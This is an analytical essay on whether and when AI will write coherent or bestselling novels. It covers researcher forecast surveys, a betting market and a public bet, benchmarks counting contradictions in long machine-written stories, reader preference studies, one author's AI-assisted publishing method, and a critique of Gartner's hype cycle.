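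The third and later forecasts come true if something happens even once. A publisher who can choose among ten thousand manuscripts can succeed with a system that usually fails, so a success would show that the system is capable but not that it is reliable. Sales also depend on the cover, the price and the advertising. The fourth forecast also requires disclosure, which might put buyers off or attract them. The fifth depends on a few judges' tastes and on prize committees' rules about which authors are eligible.

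The forecasts get harder, but more of the difficulty comes from how people respond to the book. Meeting a harder forecast also doesn't guarantee meeting an easier one. A machine's novel could reach the *Times* list as a curiosity while being full of contradictions, and a flawless one could sell only forty copies. A critic therefore has to choose the forecast that matches the claim they are attacking. If no machine has won a prize by the end of 2030, that will count against anyone who gave prizes a high probability, but not against someone who predicted only that the books would be consistent.

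### How researchers answered the bestseller question

The longest series of real forecasts about machine-written novels comes from surveys of AI researchers, starting with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 they surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied, 21% of those contacted. One of the survey's 32 milestones was for AI to produce a piece of fiction, either a novel or a short story, that was "good enough" to become a *New York Times* bestseller. Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, and just 27 gave forecasts for this one.

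The wording is awkward. The *Times* list ranks books by sales, but "good enough" invites respondents to think about quality, and a single short story rarely comes out as a book. The survey also asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory might have the ability for a decade without using it, and no one outside would know, so feasibility is close to useless as a criterion for resolving a forecast. It does keep the question on capability, whereas a question about actual bestsellers would also measure marketing.

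Later accounts of the 2016 survey give different years for a 50% chance of success, including 2046 and 2059. The original paper's table gives 33 years, or 2049. All three years are based on answers from the same 27 people.

The 2046 figure leaves out almost half of the respondents. Grace and colleagues asked some of them in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results from the research project that ran the survey, lists the unprocessed medians. Among the fifteen people who gave years, the median for a 50% chance was 30 years, hence 2046.

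Grace and colleagues combined everyone's answers by drawing a smooth curve through each person's three points to show the probability rising over time. They then averaged the curves year by year, and the average reached 50% in 2049.

The 2059 figure comes from a reanalysis by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Two numbers determine each respondent's curve. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each number across all respondents and drew one curve from the two medians. They chose this method because of evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers.

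A simplified case shows why the methods can disagree. Suppose three forecasters give 95%, 30% and 25% for the year 2049. The average is 50%, so averaging gives 2049. But the middle forecaster is only at 30% and won't reach 50% for some years, so using the median gives a later date. Neither date is a mistake, but 2049 is the one to quote for what the 2016 survey originally reported.

The choice of method affects how much opinion appears to have changed. Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey, mostly in autumn 2019, and analysed forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences. They improved the question by asking when AI would write a novel that "reaches" the list, and when this would be "achieved and made public", so that anyone could check. The 35 people who answered it put the 50% point in 2034. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a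 move of 25 years, from 2059 to 2034. The 2016 method also gives 2034 for the new survey, but it gives 2049 for the old one, so the move is only 15 years.

Either way, researchers' forecasts had moved earlier even though the event had become harder, because a book now had to be written, published and bought. That suggests a real change of mind, but the samples were small and contained mostly different people. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the difference on this milestone just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Among the 2019 respondents who answered in years, estimates of the time until a 50% chance ranged from 3 to 1,000 years. Only one person answered the bestseller question in both surveys, and that person's forecast moved later, from 50 years in 2016 to 70 years in 2019.

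In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues returned to the original wording for surveys in the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The first had 738 participants. The second covered six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 participants, of whom around 250 gave estimates for each task. The technology news site The Decoder puts the 50% point for the bestseller at around 2038 in the 2022 survey and around 2030 in the 2023 survey.

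| Survey | Participants | What had to happen | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | A laboratory could produce a novel or short story good enough for the list | 2049 |
| 2019 | 296 | A novel reaches the list, publicly | 2034 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | About 2038 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | About 2030 |

The last two rows are the safest to compare because the question was the same. ChatGPT came out between those surveys, and the expected wait fell from about sixteen years to about seven. Grace and colleagues tested the change among participants who had answered in years and found it significant, with a fall of about six years after excluding the most extreme answers. The 2019 row does not fit a smooth trend, because its predicted date is earlier than the 2022 one even though its event was harder.

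Each of these figures is the year by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. The method also assumes that everyone thinks it will happen eventually. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, which affects the median in much the same way as any other very late date. But a critic may believe that machines will never write such a book, and the published year doesn't show how many researchers agree.

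### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two ways of putting the question in 2016 should have produced consistent answers, because "In how many years will there be a 10% chance?" and "How likely is it within ten years?" are both about the same curve of probability over time. For the bestseller, the median answer to the first question was ten years, which means a 10% chance within ten years. The other group of researchers, who answered the second question, gave a median of 1%.

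The two groups' forecasts still differ over longer periods. According to AI Impacts, the group that gave probabilities had medians of 25% within 20 years and 62.5% within 50. A straight line between those points reaches 50% at 40 years, or 2056, a decade later than the date from the group that gave years.

With fifteen people in one group and twelve in the other, chance could explain some of this. It can't explain the general pattern, because Grace and colleagues found that wording affected the answers to every prediction question they asked. The effect remained in their 2023 survey, which had far more participants. One question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers of participants who gave years implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34.

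Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the surveys combine the two. It is also unclear why the two wordings get different answers. Asking for a year may encourage people to picture the event happening, while asking for the chance within ten years may remind them how short ten years is. The difference makes it harder to claim that researchers expected too much of AI, or too little. Even before the outcome is known, a critic can make them look more excitable or more cautious by quoting only the answers to one wording. A record of the forecast should therefore include the exact question as well as the number.

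### A market on a machine-written bestseller

On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions, one user asked whether a book "claimed to be written by an AI" would make the *Times* list before the end of 2025. The question referred to a page on the newspaper's site that shows the top five sellers in each of eleven categories. No such book appeared, and the market resolved NO.

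This result is not necessarily a defeat for the enthusiasts, because the creator's answers to traders show that a YES required public credit to an AI, whatever name was on the cover. A book published under Al Gore's name would count if he said that an AI had written it, but a bestseller that an AI had secretly written would not. Nor would a book that a person wrote and an AI edited. The creator admitted that the cases in between were a matter of judgement.

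For the question to resolve YES, somebody had to publish such a book, disclose that a machine wrote it, and sell enough copies to reach a top five. Sales would depend partly on whether shops stocked it. One trader posted a BBC report in which James Daunt, the head of the British bookseller Waterstones, said that his shops would stock AI-made books if they were clearly labelled and customers wanted them, but that he did not expect this to happen.

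An example with invented numbers shows how little the NO reveals about capability. If by 2025 an AI system could write a book good enough to sell, there might be a one-in-four chance that a publisher with some reach would issue such a book and credit the machine, and a one-in-ten chance that it would then reach a top five. The chance of a YES would be 2.5%, so the market would resolve NO 97.5% of the time even though the system had the ability. If no system could write such a book, the market would resolve NO nearly every time. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the ability existed should therefore lower it only to about 49.4% after a NO.

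A YES would have been hard to interpret too. The question covered any book, not just novels, and one trader noticed that four of the eleven categories were for children or young adults, so a picture book might have been enough. Another trader bet on YES because a publisher might claim that a machine had written a book even if it had not really done the writing. The market was still a reasonable test of the prediction that the public would buy a book openly written by a machine by the end of 2025, which turned out to be wrong.

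Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, have been estimating since July 2022 when the first AI-generated book will make the list. In August 2025 they estimated October 2029, and on a related question they gave a 52% chance that a book by a language model would make the list before 2030. Those dates are slightly earlier than the one from the 2023 researcher survey, even though the Metaculus questions were about a real listing and the survey question was only about the ability to earn one. Because an ability normally comes before its results, the two groups disagree by more than the gap between their dates. However, the Metaculus forecasters had seen almost two more years of progress.

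### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks in Marcus's newsletter and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses.

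These terms show whose expectation is being tested, at least on one side. Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 breaks even only if the chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Brundage may have had other reasons to bet, such as publicity for his view, but the odds suggest he was very confident. They reveal much less about Marcus, because anyone who thought Brundage had less than a 91% chance should have been glad to take the other side, even if they expected him to win.

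One of the tasks is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with little or no human involvement. The deadline is clear. The wording also avoids a difficulty with the fifth forecast above, since a book can be of prize-winning quality even if the rules stop it from competing. But somebody has to read a book to decide whether it is of Pulitzer calibre, and readers disagree even about the books that win. "Little or no" involvement could mean a single prompt or a weekend of editing. The clause gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether one excellent novel picked from thousands would be enough. Taken literally, it also requires non-fiction, so a novel alone would not satisfy it, however good.

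A dispute over these words could decide the bet. Two of the other tasks set a similar standard, for screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage still wins if AI fails any two of the ten tasks. If AI managed the other seven, he would need only one of these three, and the two men might end up arguing about whether a particular novel deserved a Pulitzer.

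The bet is still open in December 2026, with just over a year to run. Brundage could win even if AI hasn't written a great book, because the other tasks could make up the eight he needs, and he could lose even if it has. Anyone interested in novels will therefore learn more from the judges' decision on that clause than from the overall result.

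## Testing whether AI can write a coherent novel

There is already evidence of how well AI writes novels, even though Marcus and Brundage's bet hasn't ended. Researchers have been getting language models to write longer and longer stories and counting the mistakes, and in 2026 some of those stories reached the length of a commercial novel.

### Why length is hard

Every page of a story has to agree with all the pages before it. If a man goes to prison in chapter three, he can't attend a wedding in chapter thirty unless he has been released. Suppose we divide a story into 1,000-word passages, any two of which might contradict each other. A 10,000-word story has ten passages, which form 45 pairs. A 100,000-word story has a hundred passages, which form 4,950 pairs, so making the story ten times as long creates 110 times as many opportunities for a contradiction.

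Most pairs of passages have no facts in common, so mistakes needn't multiply as fast as the number of pairs does. But *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) argues that the work of staying consistent still grows faster than the story does, and that this is what now holds back machine-written novels. A long story also has to resolve what it sets up. If a mystery writer shows the reader a locked box in chapter two, the writer has to open it eventually, and may have to remember for 200 pages that it is still shut.

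### Ways of writing a long story

The simplest method is to ask for the whole story at once. Models used to stop far too early. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and a late-2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 1,241 on average, while GPT-5 wrote about 9,050. Newer models still miss the requested length. Wan and Chen accepted only stories within 20% of 10,000 words, and 21% of first attempts by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash qualified, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A 20,000-word story barely fits within the limit on a single answer. Developers can train models to write longer answers, but good training texts of that length are scarce, and the computation needed for training rises with the square of the length.

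Most AI systems for writing novels first produce an outline, then write each chapter from it. The outline gives the book a structure, but it doesn't include details the model adds while writing the chapters. If the model gives the heroine a limp in chapter four, the outline won't mention it, and she may run normally in chapter nine.

The usual remedy is a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after each chapter and uses, along with the outline, to write the next one. But each new summary paraphrases the last, which can introduce errors. Wan and Chen traced one such error in a 100,000-word story about a videotape that plants false memories in anyone born after 1990, a premise that makes birth dates vital to the plot. In chapter 14, a character named Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. By chapter 37, the summary gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and two chapters later she says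 she was born on 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so lack of space did not cause the error.

Other systems store facts in a database. One of these, DOME, records the people and relationships in each chapter as a network, which it checks before writing the next chapter. It needed about 3,500 calls to the language model to write one 10,000-word story, and its stories had more contradictions than those of any other method Wan and Chen tried.

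The researchers' own system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record in three parts, which the model edits entry by entry. The first part describes each character's present situation, including where they are and what they want, know and own. The second lists past events that matter later but aren't in the outline. The third lists promises made to the reader, such as a planted clue or a threatened confrontation, and each promise stays on the list until it is fulfilled in a chapter.

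The model expands the user's request into a premise, a synopsis and a chapter outline, and the outline then stays fixed. A 100,000-word book gets forty chapters. Before each chapter the model receives the request, the outline and the record, but none of the earlier prose. It can reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches for particular facts. It then writes the chapter, and the software rejects any draft more than 20% above or below its target length. The model may correct up to three passages, in this chapter or an earlier one, before it updates the record. By the end of one 110,700-word story, the record listed 17 characters, 153 past events and six unkept promises, and was about a sixth as long as the story.

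A record like this preserves errors along with facts. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. Four chapters later, the model called him Bishop Haldane, entered the new name in the record, and used it from then on. The model could have searched for the old name, but it almost never ran searches.

One improvement is to check each piece of text before accepting it. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this scene by scene. The software lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what it must leave unchanged, then has the model rewrite any sentences that break these rules. With a target of 3,000 words, contradictions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. However, the comparison used twenty stories per method, so one extra contradiction in a 5,000-word story would raise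 the average by 0.1.

### Counting contradictions

The figures just given are consistency error densities, meaning the number of contradictions per 10,000 words of a story. A story with six contradictions in 15,000 words has a density of 4. A model's score is the average density of all its stories, and lower is better.

Li, Guo and colleagues introduced the measure with a benchmark called ConStory-Bench. It has 2,000 prompts, mostly a few sentences long; one is a request for a story about a small-town dog on a strict diet. A second language model, o4-mini, checks each finished story for nineteen types of contradiction, from impossible dates to characters who forget what they can do. It has to quote both conflicting passages. In one example, a box of books is labeled as donated in 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother giving them away when she was in middle school, in the late 1970s.

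GPT-5 had the lowest density of contradictions, at 0.113, or about one in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520. A small open model trained to handle long texts scored worst, at 3.664. Mistakes about facts and time were the most common, and they tended to appear around the middle of a story. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, while confusions of viewpoint, such as a slip from "I" to "she", came after only about 5%. A record of past events might prevent the contradictions about geography, which are failures of memory over a distance, but it would do little to prevent confusions of viewpoint.

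The researchers also tested the automated judge by having a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. They gave the stories to the judge and to two professional web novelists. The judge found 550 of the errors, and 88% of what it reported was correct. The novelists found about 140 each. But they were paid a dollar a story and read all 200 in two days, which left under ten minutes per story even if they worked sixteen hours a day, so the result doesn't establish that machines are better copy-editors than people. The test does show that a fast human reader misses most contradictions, and many people who buy genre fiction read fast.

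### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

ConStory-Bench covers stories of up to about 10,000 words. It can't simply be extended to novels, because a model that reads a whole novel doesn't list everything wrong with it. In an early trial, the model Wan and Chen used as a judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and only 9.3 in 100,000-word ones. The rate per word was about half as high in the longer stories, probably because the judge's list was incomplete.

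Wan and Chen had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. For example, a birth date in the final chapter counts if it contradicts the one given in the first. To check that the judge could detect contradictions between distant passages, they planted 120 blatant ones in stories of different lengths, some with the conflicting passages about 100,000 words apart. The judge found all 120.

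They then compared NSTAgent with a rolling summary, using two models and the same outlines for both methods. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words. Each length had 100 prompts, except the longest, which had 50.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
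| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words the record made no difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because a summary can hold everything that matters in so short a story. From 20,000 words up it helped both models, and it helped most at 100,000. With the rolling summary, error density rose by 29% for one model and 41% for the other as the stories grew tenfold. Coherence declined but did not collapse, which is evidence against the view that models lose track of the story after a few chapters.

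Wan and Chen also tested parts of NSTAgent by removing them, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words. The full system had a density of 8.4. Without the record, density rose to 9.4, even though the model went back to earlier chapters far more often to compensate. Without the ability to reread, search and correct, it rose to 9.8. Wan and Chen give most of the credit to the record, but in this test those abilities mattered at least as much.

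Writing a 100,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $1.32 on average, based on a handful of stories at off-peak prices. That figure includes the provider's discount for text that the software sends repeatedly. Without the discount, it would be $2.28.

### Whether 72 contradictions are too many

With both models, NSTAgent's longest stories had about 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words. If that rate held, a 100,000-word book would have about 72, or roughly one every five paperback pages.

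Assuming an even density is fairly reasonable, since complete 10,000-word stories by the same system scored 6.4 and 6.8. But multiplying by ten counts each abandoned plot thread ten times, because the judge looked for these threads across the whole book, while the density divides their number by the length of the final stretch alone. Counting each thread once brings the total to about 65 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 55 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

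Even those totals are uncertain. In the test with planted errors, the judge reported each contradiction under about four different types on average. If it treated natural contradictions the same way, 72 reports would mean only about 18 separate mistakes. It also reported the specified type of contradiction in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none. But the planted errors were blatant, and nobody knows how many subtle ones the judge missed. The true number of contradictions could be under 20 or well over 70.

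The inconsistencies also vary in seriousness. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's longest stories, the most common types were numbers that didn't match, characters who misremembered their own past, and journeys or waits that changed length. A reader halfway through a thriller may not notice that a three-day drive has become a four-day one, but will probably notice that a bishop's name has changed. A book with sixty inconsistencies, most of them as minor as the change in the drive, would need more copy-editing but could still be coherent in the ordinary sense that people can follow it and believe in it.

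A count for human novels would settle the matter, but no study appears to have run this test on published ones. The closest is *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which ran an automated plot-hole detector on short stories. It flagged a continuity error in 31% of the human originals and in 45% of the summaries GPT-4o wrote of them. However, a summary may look inconsistent only because it leaves out an explanation, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The human figure is more useful here, though it must include some false alarms as well as real mistakes.

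Densities are useful only for comparing systems that the same judge has marked under the same rules, so scores from different studies are no substitute for a count of published novels. Wan and Chen's lowest density, 6.4, is more than fifty times GPT-5's 0.113 on the original benchmark, but this doesn't show that the newer models are fifty times worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing without any special method, scored 1.07 in Li, Yang and colleagues' tests and 9.3 in Wan and Chen's. The stories differed in length, but most of the gap probably came from differences in the judge and its instructions. Wan and Chen found that one change to how they marked the passages under review nearly tripled the number of reports.

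The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also belongs to the same family as one of the two writers, and language models can favour text by models in their own family, so it is unwise to compare the DeepSeek columns of the table with the GPT columns. Any bias towards DeepSeek's prose matters less when comparing the two methods, since it should help the rolling summary as much as the record.

### Consistency and quality

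A consistent story can still be dull, so Wan and Chen also had the judge score the writing from one to ten. NSTAgent scored between 9.0 and 9.3 at every length, so by this measure its prose does not get worse as the book gets longer. But the same judge gave 9.2 to stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single pass. A judge that gives nearly everything a nine is not much help in telling a good novel from a passable one, and no human rated any of these stories.

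*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) reports the most careful test of pieces shorter than a novel. In it, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by an AI model and one by an expert human writer, and chose the better one, making 10,920 judgements in all. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of about eight to one on quality and six to one on fidelity to the intended style. General readers saw no difference in style and preferred the AI writing on quality, choosing it in 50 to 62% of trials depending on the model. The models did better after training on copyrighted books.

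So whether readers prefer AI writing depends on who is reading. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from several earlier sets of blind ratings. It attributes their conflicting results to differences in what readers care about, which correspond partly to their expertise. It covers only short stories in English and warns that the findings may not apply to long fiction.

More recent models seem to do better still. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 to support its claim that evaluators now often find the leading models' stories and prose more pleasing than human ones. This is good evidence that a machine can write an attractive page but weak evidence about a novel, because a reader who enjoys 300 words may be sick of the same voice by page 100, and none of these tests requires anyone to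 read that far.

### The same story again

Thennal D K and Hatzel studied a different weakness. They took 44 prompts from an online forum where amateurs write stories on a given theme, and collected popular human stories of 200 to 300 words for each. Ten language models wrote stories on the same prompts. They then compared the stories three at a time, to determine which of two had a plot more similar to that of a reference story.

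In a sample of 100 such comparisons, when the reference story was by one model and the choice was between a person's story and a different model's, human annotators picked the different model's 91% of the time. Much larger automated comparisons also found that most models' stories resembled another story by the same model more than the alternative 80 to 90% of the time, compared with 31% for human stories. Telling the models to avoid obvious ideas, or raising the setting that makes their word choices more random, hardly reduced the similarity.

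Even a human story usually resembled a machine's story more than another human's. In eleven such comparisons, the annotators chose the machine's story as the more similar one 73% of the time. That makes sense if the models write something close to an average story. Human stories differ from the average in different ways, so each is closer to the average than to other human stories.

Similarity among a model's stories doesn't count against any single book, because someone who has read only one can't know that the next will be much the same. The second forecast from the previous section doesn't test for this similarity. In that forecast, each subscriber to a reading app receives one novel, so a model could pass with twenty versions of one plot. It's unclear how far the finding extends to novels, because a 250-word story on a fixed prompt leaves little room to vary, while a long book has more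 room to develop or to repeat itself.

A person can reduce the sameness by supplying the ideas, which is how the best-known producer of machine-written novels works.

### Coral Hart's method

A South African romance writer who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart says she has published more than 370 books with AI since February 2025. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, calculates that this is about four a week. In an AFP interview that appeared in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), Hart said that when she began, she wrote a paragraph at a time, with two or three prompts for each, but that she "can now draft the whole book in one sequence."

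Each novel takes a good deal of work before and after the AI drafts it. Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and spent three months learning the models and building a system around them. For each book she decides the concept, the style, the details of the characters and the outline of every chapter. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue and Claude good at structure, and she uses Grok for the sex scenes. The first draft is usually poor. AI then edits it for story problems and checks it again for dropped plot threads and changed eye colours. Finally, a human proofreader removes phrases that sound like AI and does some rewriting.

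Hart says a chatbot told to write a book without that preparation will return "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She has a reason to stress the need for a method, since she has trained several hundred people in hers and is about to sell software based on it. Nobody outside her operation has measured how consistent the books are or how much the proofreader changes. Her account is still plausible, because her steps closely match what researchers found they needed: an outline, chapters written in order and a separate search for contradictions.

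Because Hart does these steps herself, her books wouldn't qualify under the forecasts in the previous section, which allow a person one paragraph of instructions and no rewriting. NSTAgent produces its own outline from a short request, so software can do the outlining too, but no test has compared whether romance readers would like its outlines as much as Hart's. Even without AI, novelists in this market don't always write alone. Hart told the Guardian that she knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

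### Where the five forecasts stand

AI can now write a book-length story from a short prompt with no human help. Given a target of 100,000 words, NSTAgent wrote stories that averaged about 108,000 words with one model and 95,000 with the other, and they were about as consistent at the end as a story a tenth as long. Neither model was among the strongest on sale in December 2026, so the best systems can probably do better. If "coherent" means only that the same characters pursue the same plot to an ending, the prediction that AI will write a coherent novel has very likely come true already. These results don't settle the stricter forecasts, which run to the end of 2030.

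The first, that machine-written novels will contain no more contradictions than all but the worst published ones, has had no fair test. The densities give little indication of the result, because nobody knows how the second-worst of twenty published novels would score. Generating twenty novels would cost about $26 at Wan and Chen's prices. Most of the expense would be paying the three copy-editors, who would have to read slowly. If each caught only 14% of the contradictions, like the web novelists in Li, Guo and colleagues' study, and they missed things independently, at least two of the three would agree on only about 5%. They would then confirm only three or four contradictions in a book that had 65, and the ranking would be mostly luck.

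The second prediction, that readers will finish AI-written novels about as often as published ones, is also untested. Hart argues that "Readers don't read rubbish books; they return them," and her sales suggest that many buyers are content. But humans outline and correct her books, and a buyer who gives up partway through a cheap romance may not bother to return it.

The third requires a place among the year's fifty best-selling novels in a genre, and no publisher is known to have achieved that with a machine-written book and a complete log to prove it. One of Hart's novels reached Amazon's top 100, but that is a different list, and the novel would fail anyway because it had human help. The fourth requires a *New York Times* bestseller that openly names an AI system as its author, which hasn't happened as far as anyone knows. The people best placed to try have little wish to do so. Hart,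 for example, mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it.

No novel that the judges knew to be machine-written has won any of the four prizes in the fifth forecast. Machine-written prose has come close to other honours without the judges knowing its origin. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* discusses literary prizes that have gone to apparently AI-generated stories. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thelyson Orelien came off the shortlist for France's Goncourt prize after accusations that he had used AI, which his publisher confirmed. A shortlisting shows that the text impressed literary judges, but only a log of the writing could show how much of it a machine wrote.

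## Telling progress in capability from a hype cycle

AI-written stories became longer and more consistent while many businesses were losing patience with the technology. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, BigDATAwire (2025) reported that the research firm Gartner had placed generative AI, which produces text and images, in the "Trough of Disillusionment", a stage of its hype cycle. The cycle is the best-known account of how excitement about a technology rises and falls. People who call chatbots overhyped often cite it, and so do people who expect the disappointment to pass. Both groups assume that technologies usually follow the cycle and that a technology's place in it indicates how well it works.

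### Gartner's five phases

In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the cycle begins with an "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or a product launch that gets people talking. Use then grows towards a "peak of inflated expectations", where there is still more hype than proof. In the trough that follows, the excitement fades and early customers report poor performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", they start to see benefits, and others work out how to adapt the product to their needs. On the "plateau of productivity", the innovation becomes mainstream. Gartner says the whole cycle often takes three to five years, though some innovations "fall off along the way".

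The hype cycle is based on a graph Howard Fosdick published in 1992, in which publicity for a technology peaked well before the technology was useful to a computer department. Fosdick didn't assume that the technology would go on to succeed. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, adapted the graph in 1995, and in her version the line always rises again after the trough.

The evidence that technologies follow this route is poor. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors,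 and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". Three cases can't establish how common any pattern is, but they cast doubt on the idea that every technology follows the same curve.

The broadest check came from Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who reviewed every emerging-technology chart that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", which *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes with approval. He thinks the curve seems true because people remember selectively, recalling the early hype around many of the technologies that survived.

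The technologies on Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995, had a range of outcomes. According to Mullany's *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that nobody remarks on it, while "emergent computing" disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost finished but took decades longer.

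### A curve without units

Almost any history can fit the hype cycle, because neither axis has units. Gartner says the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to an innovation's proven value over time. An analyst could measure expectations by counting newspaper articles or internet searches, adding up investment, following share prices or surveying managers, and these measures don't always move together.

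Suppose that five such measures are unrelated, and that each consists of four different yearly figures in random order. There are 24 possible orders, and in five of them the figures go up, then down, then up again. Each measure therefore has a 21% chance of looking like a small hype cycle. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (19/24)^5, or about 69%, so an analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the figures will usually find a cycle even though the order is random.

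The hype cycle model is even harder to disprove because it gives no firm dates. If interest in a technology falls, that can be read as the technology passing its peak. If interest rises again, the technology may be recovering, or its real peak may be still to come. If interest never recovers, the technology can be said to have dropped out of the cycle.

An analyst can also put much the same technology at two points on the hype cycle by renaming it. A year after generative AI entered the trough, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed AI agents, which are themselves language models, at the peak of inflated expectations. Only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner could fairly reply that chatbots and agents are different products with different customers, and the distinction may help a manager who has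 to buy one of them. But if the positions describe products, we can't tell from them whether language models are improving.

The reasons Gartner gives for disappointment with AI have as much to do with customers as with models. BigDATAwire reported Gartner's finding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI. Gartner (2026) wrote in October that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they earn back their cost. The same article makes a testable forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects using agents by the end of 2027. Cancellations alone would not show that the models lack capability, because a company might cancel a project if the agent kept making mistakes or if it worked well but cost too much.

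Gartner could make the hype cycle testable too, but it would have to choose one measure of expectations in advance, define how far it must fall to count as a trough, and set a deadline for the recovery. It would also have to follow every technology on the original list, including those that later disappeared from the charts.

### Promises that failed

Some disappointment with AI was justified. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations". By 1985 nothing of the kind had happened. The programs of that era impressed people on small laboratory problems but failed on practical ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. Part of the reason was that, for many of the problems researchers had chosen,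 the work required by every known method grows explosively as the problem gets bigger.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual story that a 1973 report brought on the first "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote the report, which was critical of AI, for Britain's Science Research Council. It is usually said to have destroyed support for AI in Britain and made funders elsewhere more doubtful. The council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on automation and research on the brain, and opposed only the ambitious attempt to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. American funding tightened partly because Congress, worried about the military's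 power over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work with no direct military use.

Haigh also looked for signs of an AI winter in the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what was supposedly the worst period, it had 3,500. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

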